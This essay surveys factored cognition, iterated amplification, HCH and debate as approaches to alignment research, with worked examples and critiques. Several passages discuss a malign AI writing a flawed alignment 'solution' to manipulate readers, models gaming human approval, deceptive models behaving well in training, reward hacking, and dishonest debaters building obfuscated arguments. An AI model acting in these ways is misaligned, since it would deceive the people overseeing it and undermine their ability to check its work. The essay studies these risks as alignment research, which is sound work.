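# Factored cognition and amplification for alignment research with predictive models

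## Factored cognition, amplification and predictive models

Factored cognition solves a hard problem by dividing it into small questions and giving each one to a separate worker with limited context, either a person or a run of a language model. Since the late 2010s, some AI safety researchers have hoped to use this method to get AI systems to do work that no single person or model call could do. One candidate is alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers intend. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued that this plan runs into a specific difficulty when the model is a predictor of text, and that the difficulty depends on what people do with the answers.

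Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company asked nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find a good way to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Each copy got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, or thinking about reweighting the training data. Suppose that all nine copies now hand in a write-up.

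A researcher could read the write-ups and combine them by hand. No copy would then see what another wrote, so the nine copies would be parallel runs.

The researcher could also chain the runs by pasting one copy's findings into another's prompt and asking it to carry on from there. This is closer to what Anthropic did. Its agents worked side by side, but each could read and reuse the others' results through a forum and a code store, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of the experiment. So although the report calls the agents "parallel", they were chained in the sense used here. A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, takes the chaining further. Five agents start every iteration in a fresh session, look at a leaderboard of everything the group has tried, and extend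 one another's code.

Or the researcher could train the model on the combined answer, so that the next version gives it directly. Chen and colleagues banned a similar step. Their agents were repairing small models, and a monitor rejected any repair whose training data came from the agent itself or from another frontier model. They wanted to be sure that any gain came from the agent's method and not from copying a stronger system. Hubinger and colleagues worry about training on AI-written answers for a different reason.

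### Dividing the work and learning from the result

The research non-profit Ought introduces its term "factored cognition" with a thought experiment. With fifteen minutes and a computer, you probably couldn't answer a question about an unfamiliar area of physics, because that is too little time to learn the field. Now suppose that during those minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has fifteen minutes of subjective time. Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls this a one-step amplification. If each of the 100 assistants has 100 assistants too, the original question can draw on 10,101 quarter-hours of attention, a little over 2,500 hours, although nobody has worked on it for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought set out to study what such a tree of workers could do and which tasks it could not.

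Amplification means using many calls to a model, coordinated by a human or by a model that imitates one, to answer questions that a single call could not. Distillation means training a model to give the answers from this slower process directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) combined the two in a training loop. A human splits a question into parts, copies of the model answer them, and the human combines the answers into a reply. The model then learns from that reply and becomes a better assistant for the next round. The method is meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy or the security of a large network, where no person can demonstrate the right answer or reliably judge someone else's.

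In imitative amplification, a model learns by imitating a human who can consult the model. The idealised limit of this loop is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a human who can ask subquestions of copies of the same human, who can in turn consult further copies, and so on.

In the 2018 design, the model learns to predict the output of a human working with copies of the model, so its training target is text that an AI helped to write. This hardly mattered at the time, because Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on small algorithmic puzzles, and a network trained only on permutations and graphs would not benefit from inferring who wrote the answers. It became important later, because a model trained on much of the internet might well make better predictions by inferring this.

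### Cameras and hidden states

A predictive model forecasts the next observations from those it has been given. Hubinger and colleagues base their description of such a model on an earlier report by Christiano and two co-authors, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault and a model forecasts the camera's frames. To forecast them well, the model must estimate hidden states, which are things the camera never films, such as a thief on the way to the vault or the wall that holds the camera up. It must also represent how the camera turns the state of the world into a picture.

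For a language model, the "camera" is the whole data-collection process. People do things in the world, some of it reaches the internet, scrapers gather part of that, filters discard more, and a tokenizer splits the rest into tokens. If something could never get through this process, there is no way to ask the model about it. The proposal mostly assumes cameras that capture a great deal, including one that points at an alignment researcher's desk, because anyone who can build such a camera can add its output to the training data.

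The conditional is the set of observations that the model takes as given. A prompt usually supplies these observations, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, can also supply them and can carry far more evidence than fits into a prompt. One framework can therefore cover both pasting an answer into the next run and training the model on that answer, even though an engineer would regard them as quite different operations.

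Given a conditional, the model infers which states of the world would best explain it, then predicts what the camera would show next. The inferred states can include past ones. For example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose the conditional shows Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while a model whose data show that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

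This machinery makes a predictor useful for research. Someone can give the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from one year later, which requires the model to predict what happened in between.

### Observations are not facts

Users can condition a predictive model only on observations, such as a camera frame that shows a diamond in a vault. This is called an observation conditional. It doesn't guarantee that the diamond is there, because a thief could produce the same frame by putting a screen in front of the camera. To condition on an actual state of the world, users have to choose observations that make that state likely.

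Their text example comes from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would say. With "ARC Technical Report" added before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the report about the diamond), the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution. The new heading produced a document that *claims* to solve alignment, but the example doesn't show whether the rest of such a document would be the model's best attempt at a solution or just what people tend to write under a confident title.

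A prompt can include more observations, such as a date, a web address, critical discussion by other experts, or even cryptographically signed endorsements from named researchers. These rule out jokes and fiction fairly well, but a sufficiently capable forger could have faked any of them.

### Why the model should predict people

Users of a model that only predicts have to decide whose work it should predict. Hubinger and colleagues want it to predict the most useful things that humans could plausibly write, and their standard example is alignment research by humans. They consider text by people, even rare and unusual people, fairly safe to read. They don't have the same confidence in text by AI systems, because those systems may be unsafe, and an accurate prediction of an unsafe system's output can be as harmful as the output itself.

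A predictor may predict text by an AI author even when its users want text by a human. Another GPT-3.5 model wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that "an AI writer" had written it. When the authors asked for the byline at the top of the article, the model gave a human-sounding name, Sophia. It may have changed its guess about the author based on the text it had generated. The authors acknowledge that the evidence is unclear, because OpenAI had already tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

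The quality of the output a model is conditioned on can also change whether its source is more likely to be a human or an AI. The paper illustrates this with chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer, so a model that continued the game would be predicting a computer's moves.

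Since the paper appeared, alignment research has moved somewhat closer to the situation in chess. In Anthropic's experiment, a score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But the experiment covered a single problem with an automatic score, and the agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model, so alignment research is still nowhere near the situation in chess. Even so, a predictor trained on reports of experiments like this should be more likely than a predictor from 2022 to attribute a striking alignment result to an AI.

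An AI author need not be a problem if it is trustworthy, but a malign one would write its output to manipulate the people who read it. Suppose the model is conditioned on a complete solution to alignment appearing within a year. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one in that time, while a malign AI could quite easily publish a flawed "solution" that it wants people to adopt, so it becomes a serious candidate for the author. The model can predict such an author even if its training data contains no text by one, as long as it gives some probability to one existing. The model also doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares it to a human alignment researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice it would still be very unwise to follow.

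Simulation risk is the chance that a run predicts the output of a malign AI instead of a human. The term comes from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022), which names two things that increase the risk. The first is an improbable conditional, because the less probable it is, the more likely it becomes that an AI arranged it. Bayes' rule then gives a rough limit on how improbable a conditional can safely be. The second is the length of the history that the model has to fill in. Someone would probably build a dangerous AI during a thousand more years of predicted research, but might not during ten.

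### From amplification to the 2023 paper

Christiano and Ought started with human reasoning and asked how a machine could learn it in small, recorded steps. Ought presented the project in May 2018 and was still releasing tools for it in September 2022. By then, its software used language models as workers.

The worry about authors came from a separate discussion. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn responded to a question from Hubinger about a language model that remains an accurate model of the world whatever it is conditioned on. Jermyn's prompt introduces "Alice", the world's best alignment researcher, who then answers questions. But several authors fit this text. Alice might be a helpful expert, an overconfident human who got lucky on the tests, or a deceptive AI biding its time. Jermyn proposed instead a prompt that describes a patient human civilisation that bans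 machine learning research in 2000, spends two per cent of its income on alignment for two thousand years, and publishes a textbook. This prompt ends at the start of the textbook.

In the discussion of amplification under the post, one commenter pointed out that the simulated researchers would want to run simulations of their own, and that if they could use them only for subquestions, the result would be planet-scale HCH. This raises the question of why the model shouldn't run HCH in the first place. Another concern in the thread was that a world with such a strange history is more likely to be the work of a deceptive AI than of a cautious civilisation. That is a reason to prefer many modest simulations to one extravagant one, though the reply was that a world with enough computing power for HCH might also be one where somebody careless builds a dangerous AI.

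That September, Lucassen and Hubinger suggested that because nobody was running such simulations yet, accepting a little simulation risk might be worthwhile if it saved time elsewhere. One option they listed was to run several simulations on different sub-problems and have people use the results to solve the whole problem, though they noted that this helps only with the parts of a problem that can be divided. They also considered running simulations in sequence. In their list of open questions, they doubted that one could simply inject the results of one run into the next, because each new run would have to start from a more improbable world than the last.

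Hubinger and Jermyn extended the argument to training in their 2023 paper with Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. The argument is about predictive models, and they were unsure how well that description fits chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They concluded that a predictive model can help with alignment research that splits into separate runs, so long as each run starts from a conditional that is fairly likely on its own. Feeding one run's output into another, or training the model on the outputs, makes the model more likely to predict an AI, possibly a malign one. They therefore ruled out most factored cognition with predictive models, but left open that some form of amplification might avoid the problem.

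## How amplification trains a model on decomposed answers

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed a training loop that alternates amplification with distillation. Each round extends the range of questions the model can answer in one call.

### One round of the loop

Let M(t) be the model after t rounds of training, and H the human who works with it. When a question arrives, H writes a subquestion whose answer would help, and M(t) answers it. H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. The original question and H's final answer go into the training set as a pair, without the subquestions. Training on many such pairs produces M(t+1), which has learned to answer as H does with access to M(t). Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human with access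 to a model M. In this notation, imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

H can choose each subquestion based on the earlier answers. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage over a team of people, because many tasks are hard to do in parallel and copies of a model can work just as well one after another. But it also lets H chain calls within a round. The 2018 design therefore allows both chaining and training on outputs, the two practices that the 2023 paper warns about.

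To save human time, Christiano and colleagues add a second network, H′, that predicts what H would do. They record H working through some questions and train H′ on the records. H′ and the main model then produce the training pairs together. H′ needs much less data than the main model because it only has to learn how to divide questions and combine answers. But with H′ in H's place, networks write every answer the main model learns from.

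*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, where each game has a winner, amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how H divides questions and combines the replies.

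### Checking a four-step argument

Suppose H has time either to check one step of an argument or to read two verdicts and combine them. Somebody sends in an argument that starts from two equal numbers, a = b, neither of them zero:

1. Multiply both sides by a, which gives a² = ab.
2. Subtract b² from both sides, which gives a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factor both sides, which gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
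4. Divide both sides by a − b, which gives a + b = b.

The last line implies that a is zero, so something has gone wrong.

Let M(0) be a model that has learned to answer whatever H can answer alone, which here means checking a single step. (In the 2018 design, the model starts by answering at random and needs some training to reach this point.) In the first round, H checks two-step arguments by asking M(0) about each step separately, and accepts an argument if M(0) approves both steps. M(1) learns from many such examples to judge two steps in one call.

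In the second round, H receives the four-step argument and asks M(1) about steps 1 and 2, then about steps 3 and 4. M(1) classifies the first pair as valid and the second as invalid, because it divides by a − b, which is zero. H answers that the argument fails without having checked any of the steps, and M(2) learns to give that answer for the full argument.

However, H must remember to include the assumption a = b in the question about steps 3 and 4. Without it, those steps look like ordinary algebra, and M(1) would probably accept them. So H has to know which facts from the rest of the problem a subquestion needs before asking it, which is easy here but may not be in research.

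With two subquestions per question, each round doubles the length of argument the model can check, so M(t) can handle 2^t steps and M(10) could handle 1,024. With b subquestions, the limit is b^t steps. M(2)'s verdict stands in for a tree of seven sittings by H, one at the top, two below it and four at the bottom, although H sat only once to produce it. The division doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only ten per cent better than one, the next model still has something to learn from.

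Errors accumulate too. Suppose M(0) judges a single step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. All four verdicts will be right about 81 per cent of the time. For a 64-step argument, which takes six rounds to reach, all the verdicts will be right less than 4 per cent of the time. H could ask three copies about every step and go with the majority, which would raise that to about 63 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

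### HCH as the limit

If every round of imitation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, the model would reach HCH, the endless tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger notes that this would take infinite training data, model size and training time.

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) also describes a buildable version that uses a real prediction algorithm P. In this version, P predicts what a human would say after consulting this same system, rather than what the ideal tree would say. Christiano thought the buildable version would generally predict less well, and guessed that it would fall short of P's full capability. A commenter added that the definition of HCH may have many fixed points, some of them weird.

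### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. Each gave the model a large set of facts and asked questions about them:

- Apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times in a row and say where one item ends up.
- Find the value of a variable whose definition depends on other variables.
- Add up a function's values over all the inputs that match a pattern.
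- Find the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links.
- Find the label attached to the group of linked points that contains a given point.

A hand-written algorithm played the part of H. For the shuffle, it relied on the fact that applying a shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. A question about 40 applications therefore becomes two questions about 20, each of which becomes two about 10. H looked up the results of single applications, and these were always correct. H could work out two or three applications without the model's help, so the model learned those first and learned questions about 32 or more last. The problems also grew during training, from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever the model predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers.

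With amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that divided the questions, depending on the task. This difference matters because human time would be the main expense in a real application, and dividing a question is never harder than solving it outright.

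On the shuffle task, the model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it imitated. At each new depth, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model had been at the previous depth, because it needed several subanswers to all be correct. Errors therefore accumulated, but slowly enough for the model to learn the task.

No human decomposed the problems in these experiments, and every problem had a known solution method. The paper says that its results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages.

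### Summarising whole books

Three years later, OpenAI applied decomposition to a task people care about. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once. A fixed procedure cut each book into about 200 passages of several hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

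This greatly reduced the time needed for human supervision. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took. People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to score well on those predictions. At every level, people judged a summary only against the text that the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a series of machine-written summaries.

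For the test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 in just over 5 per cent of cases and 5 out of 7 in just over 15 per cent. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but on average the model did significantly worse than people. Many of its summaries read like lists of events.

Some mistakes came from dividing the work. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance, and a model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. This is the same failure as checking steps 3 and 4 above without knowing that a = b. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, which makes these chained runs, but that didn't solve the problem, since a mystery novel may reveal only at the end that an early detail was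 important.

Training at the higher levels went badly. Models trained only on the opening part of each book, the first group of passages and the summary that combined them, did about as well as those trained on the whole tree. A further round of training on whole trees made the largest model noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They did notice that when the model changes, its lower-level summaries change too, so at the higher levels it has to work from inputs unlike those it trained on. Any version of the loop will face this difficulty.

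"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" also left out the distillation step of the 2018 plan, which would have trained a single model to go directly from a book to its summary. That model would have needed a much longer context window, and it would have saved little computation because most of the computation was at the lowest level of the tree. The project is therefore good evidence that people can supervise divided work at scale, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to do the whole task without dividing it.

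### Imitation, approval and reward

The book project went beyond imitation by rewarding the summaries that people preferred, a difference Hubinger treats as important. In approval-based amplification, a model learns to give the answer that H, with the model's help, would approve of most, instead of copying H's answer. In recursive reward modelling, H and the model give feedback on a new model's behaviour, a reward model learns from that feedback, and the new model learns to maximise its reward.

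In the four-step example, an imitative model does well if its verdict matches H's. An approval-based model does well if H likes its answer, and H might like a persuasive defence of step 4. But people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so a model that learns from approval could come up with arguments that no human would have thought of. Hubinger expects that approval could make these models either more or less useful than HCH.

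In the limit, imitation leads towards HCH, a tree that contains only humans. Approval leads towards a tree that alternates between humans and models, in which each model optimizes for the approval of a human who in turn consults more models. Hubinger thinks it would be very hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, since any of its models might learn to game the approval it gets. A developer can also mix the two methods by adding a reward to the imitation target. If the weight shifts back to imitation by the end of training, the limit is HCH again.

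### Why amplification might be safe

Christiano and colleagues discuss the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can judge the designs well at a glance, and results from the finished system would take ten years to arrive. A developer could train a model on something quicker to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Training the model to imitate a human planner avoids this, but the model then plans no better than the human.

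With amplification, H asks what each design would cost, which neighbourhoods it would serve badly and how often it would break down, then decides how much each matters. A person can make each of these judgements, and another person can check them. Nobody has to write a formula for a good transit system, because the way H combines the answers reflects H's values, and the model learns those values together with the facts.

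The rest of the argument works by induction. M(0) behaves like a careful person. A careful person with many careful assistants should still act carefully, so H with M(0) is safe to imitate, and the same reasoning applies to M(1) and every later model. In one of Hubinger's versions, H and the current model inspect the next one for deception whenever the training target changes, so the inspector is always at least as strong as the system the new model learned to imitate. Because the limit of this process contains only humans, developers can reason about what those humans would do and give them instructions. A bad answer would have to emerge from a long series of small steps, each of which a person had found acceptable.

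In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues used imitative amplification as an example of a method that might be safer than others. They suggested that users could condition a predictive model on all the major labs pursuing imitative amplification, so that any AI the model ended up predicting would be more likely to be aligned.

But the induction depends on strong assumptions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists two of them, that training introduces no new aims and that delegation doesn't either. Hubinger acknowledges that people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy by accident, even if each of them means well. A model might also match H's answers throughout training without having learned to imitate H. And if the model compresses what it learns very efficiently, it could become stronger than the system that inspects it.

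Distillation looks like the weakest step. People can judge the small steps, but the model is trained only on whole questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn its own way of getting from question to answer, which generally won't follow the tree. They welcome this because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient. But people have then checked only how the training answers were produced, not how the trained model reaches its own. If the model is a predictor, it may also draw conclusions about who wrote those answers, which is the worry behind the 2023 objection.

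### Training on recursive calls since 2025

Researchers still train models on decomposed and recursive work, but in recent systems automatic checks or other models have mostly replaced H. The safety argument above relies on human judgement at every step, so it doesn't apply to these systems.

Two papers from 2025 train a model on its own output. In *LADDER*, a model writes several easier versions of a hard problem, then easier versions of those, until it reaches problems it can reliably solve. Reinforcement learning on the verified solutions then works back up towards the hard problem, with no human involved. Of recent methods, this is the closest to the 2018 loop, but the easier problems are practice for the hard one rather than parts of it, so the method doesn't combine their answers. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* trains a model to revise its earlier answers, and each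 partly revised answer can become the starting point of a new training task. The result is a chain of attempts at the same problem, whereas amplification produces a tree of different problems.

Other projects teach a model to delegate by training it on examples it did not produce itself. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model can make further model calls while it works through a long prompt. To train an 8-billion-parameter model for this, the researchers had it imitate filtered records of a 480-billion-parameter model using the system. They focused on the top-level call, since the lowest-level calls are ordinary requests that a model can already handle. Noticeable mistakes by the large model in following the system's instructions made the small model perform worse.

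*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses nested arithmetic, such as adding the square of 2 to the square of 3. The model sees only the current subproblem, as a worker in factored cognition would, but it learns from standard worked solutions. For *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a teacher produced 2,809 calls on chains of tasks in which each correct answer unlocks the next. The researchers kept 2,277 calls whose answers passed an automatic check and 202 that had rightly stopped after two failed attempts. They scripted when delegation happened, and the subcalls in the training data were fake, with a program supplying the replies.

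## Arguments over whether alignment research can be divided

Amplification requires someone who knows how to split a question. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote the splitting rule by hand, and for the book summaries, the books were split in page order. Nobody has such a rule for alignment research, and people disagree about whether one could exist.

The optimistic view is called the factored cognition hypothesis. It holds that if an expert could answer a question by thinking about it for a long time, many workers could answer it together, even if each sees only a small part of it.

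HCH depends on a stronger version of this hypothesis than debate does. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The right answer only needs to be supported by a tree of statements that ends in ones the judge can verify, because the debaters, who may be much cleverer than the judge, can look for that tree. In HCH, the workers have to find it themselves. They may be unable to do so even if they could check every step, as can happen with a long mathematical proof.

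People want to divide problems because, as *My decomposition of the alignment problem* points out, the degrees of freedom then add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a solution requires six choices with ten options each. There are a million possible combinations. If the choices fall into two groups of three that don't affect each other, two searches of 1,000 combinations are enough. If no choice affects any other, 60 trials are enough. But this saving depends on the choices being independent, and researchers often find out which ones interact only after they have split them up.

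### Broad problems and deep ones

Later in 2022, Adam Jermyn wrote a follow-up to his proposal about the patient civilisation, asking whether alignment is a broad problem or a deep one. If it is broad, people can work on many parts of it at the same time. A user could then ask a model for five years of alignment research many times over, with each run on a different topic. The user could also ask what the researchers in each predicted future wished they had worked on instead. But alignment might be deep, requiring a long sequence of insights that each build on the last. In that case, a thousand separate five-year runs would each cover only the first five years of that sequence.

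Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how much this matters. If p is the share of the work that workers can do in parallel, and N is the number of workers, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 80 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, 1,000 runs give a speed-up of 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about five. In a research programme that would take one team ten years, 1,000 runs would finish the eight parallel years of work in about three days, but the other two years would take as long as before. A million runs would save less than three more days. Increasing the parallel share helps much more, since at 99 per cent the same 1,000 runs give a 91-fold speed-up. The formula assumes that splitting the work and combining the results take no time, so real gains would be smaller.

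Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding workers, but faster workers can partly overcome this limit because they shorten the serial part too. If a model does every step ten times as fast as a person, the two remaining years become about ten weeks. Parallel runs can also help with a deep problem when the hard part is choosing the next step, because each run can try a different step and a person can keep the best.

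Amplification also doesn't have to be purely parallel, since H can chain calls within a round. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that to be good enough for the questions we face. Users of a predictive model can't chain runs as freely, because runs that build on other runs make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. How much of alignment research can be done in parallel therefore matters a great deal to them, and nobody has measured it.

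One critic of HCH uses a toy model to show how one person thinking for years could outperform even an enormous tree of workers who each think briefly. Suppose that understanding a problem better lets you ask better questions, so that every answer adds a fixed percentage to your understanding. For example, a worker who has one hour and gets 30 excellent answers, each adding 10 per cent, ends up with about 17 times their initial understanding. Somebody who thinks for years might gain only 0.1 per cent per question, but after 10,000 questions they would have about 22,000 times their initial understanding. Extra assistants don't help the worker, who has no time to ask a thirty-first question. The worker could ask an assistant which question to ask next, but finding the best question may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

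Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less worried because the tree would be so large. With two subquestions per question, 99 rounds of perfect training would imitate a tree of about 10^30 workers. He didn't expect such a tree's reasoning to look anything like one person's, and thought something closer to brute force might work. He guessed that imperfect training would multiply the amount of training needed by perhaps a hundred. That seems optimistic, given how errors build up from round to round. A brute-force search also still needs some way to recognise a good answer.

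### Finding the pieces

In a 2022 piece, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against this whole family of plans, which he calls problem factorisation. He labelled the piece a one-sided statement of his intuitions and described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy.

Wentworth's main evidence comes from ordinary working life. Companies have strong incentives to divide intellectual work well, but in his experience they do it badly, even when everyone is honestly trying to help. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract if the owner were also an expert in contract law. This problem persists even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to fix it. Wentworth also cited an experiment by Ought that had gone badly.

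An engineer in the discussion gave a reason for this. On a hardware project, the best fix for a laser problem may be to change the algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem may be to notice that the customer needs something slightly different from what the team had assumed. Only someone who knows about both sides can see such a solution. The members of a ten-person team therefore spend much of their time explaining things to one another, until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The engineer thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

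Wentworth also described a danger in the tree structure itself, which can arise even if every worker means well. A worker far down might ignore the assigned question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, the next worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a huge tree with many such messages, the ones that people find hardest to ignore reach the top.

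Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought companies were a poor guide to it. In most economic theories, organisations are inefficient because people want different things, whereas copies of one person share the same aims. Shah added that a company has to train every new employee in its procedures, while developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that start-ups where he had worked, with about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He attributed much of this to missing information, since even honest colleagues find it hard to know how much a piece of work contributes to the result.

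Neither side can settle this by pointing to companies, since companies don't employ thousands of identical people. Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was more hopeful about dividing mathematics than anything that touches the real world. His more practical point is that a plan to solve alignment entirely by factorisation has to divide nearly every subproblem, so a single one that can't be divided could make the plan fail. A plan that divides some of the research and leaves the rest to people doesn't have this weakness.

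He was also fairly comfortable with an arrangement more like a society than a tree, with small teams, forums, and above all experiments to check everyone's claims. Anthropic's nine research agents look more like such a society than like HCH, though they were chained runs.

In a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued more narrowly that people are very bad at factoring complex concepts unless they get a lot of numerical feedback. He gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as typical cases. He considered "intelligence", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) far too big to study in their current form.

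Christiano disagreed about the feedback, arguing that researchers can create reward hacking in the laboratory, where a model earns a high score in a way nobody intended, and measure whether a remedy works. If a safety method depends on understanding a model's internals, he argued, they can test whether they understand the internals of today's models. He was less sure about deceptive models, which behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. If such models turn out to be a real problem, he thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could study them in the same way. Alfour doubted that good results in the laboratory would carry over to real life.

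Christiano and Alfour could both be right about factoring. In Christiano's examples, somebody has already turned a vague concept into something measurable. Alfour's complaint is mostly about the work that comes before that.

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano to consider workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. The one-day limit came from the training plan, because tasks that took each person a month would yield too few examples.

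Yudkowsky could see only one way to divide the work, in which the workers follow rules they don't understand, like the parts of a computer. In that case, their good intentions wouldn't make the system safe. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces fluent Chinese by following written instructions without knowing the language. That person's taste in food wouldn't affect a dinner order produced this way.

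Christiano agreed that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, and said his argument had never assumed that they do. He thought systems go wrong because something in them optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. On Hessian-free optimization, he thought the two of them disagreed about how far people can divide thinking. He proposed looking for simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

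This reply is reasonable on safety, at least as a goal, but it addresses ability much less, since Christiano didn't explain how the one-day workers would get to calculus. Yudkowsky's example is also too harsh for today's models, which can already do calculus when they start a task. The harder question for alignment research is whether short runs could produce a concept that none of them started with.

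### When nobody can find the flaw

Even if the workers divide the work well and complete every piece, someone still has to judge the whole. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They found that a debater with the wrong answer could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong although neither can say where the mistake is.

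Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. One of these claims must be false. But always knowing which one would let the honest debater factor the number, so they can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The honest debater's own argument is a proof that the quick test works, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to it.

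Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a debate judge, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with the physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step.

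A false step in a long argument is hard to catch. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If workers report that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound, and their doubts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps hold is about 37 per cent. A sound argument of the same length could get the same reports, and therefore the same 37 per cent. Some worker could recognise the division by zero in the false proof that a + b = b, but no worker can recognise the bad step here, so dividing the argument further doesn't help.

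*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out in full for a human to judge may be far too long for the debaters to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is quite short. Similarly, experts may have good reason, from years of experience, to be 90 per cent sure of something, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

Barnes and Christiano considered this a possible limit on amplification as well as debate. They concluded that judges may only be able to trust arguments that are small enough to check for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them.

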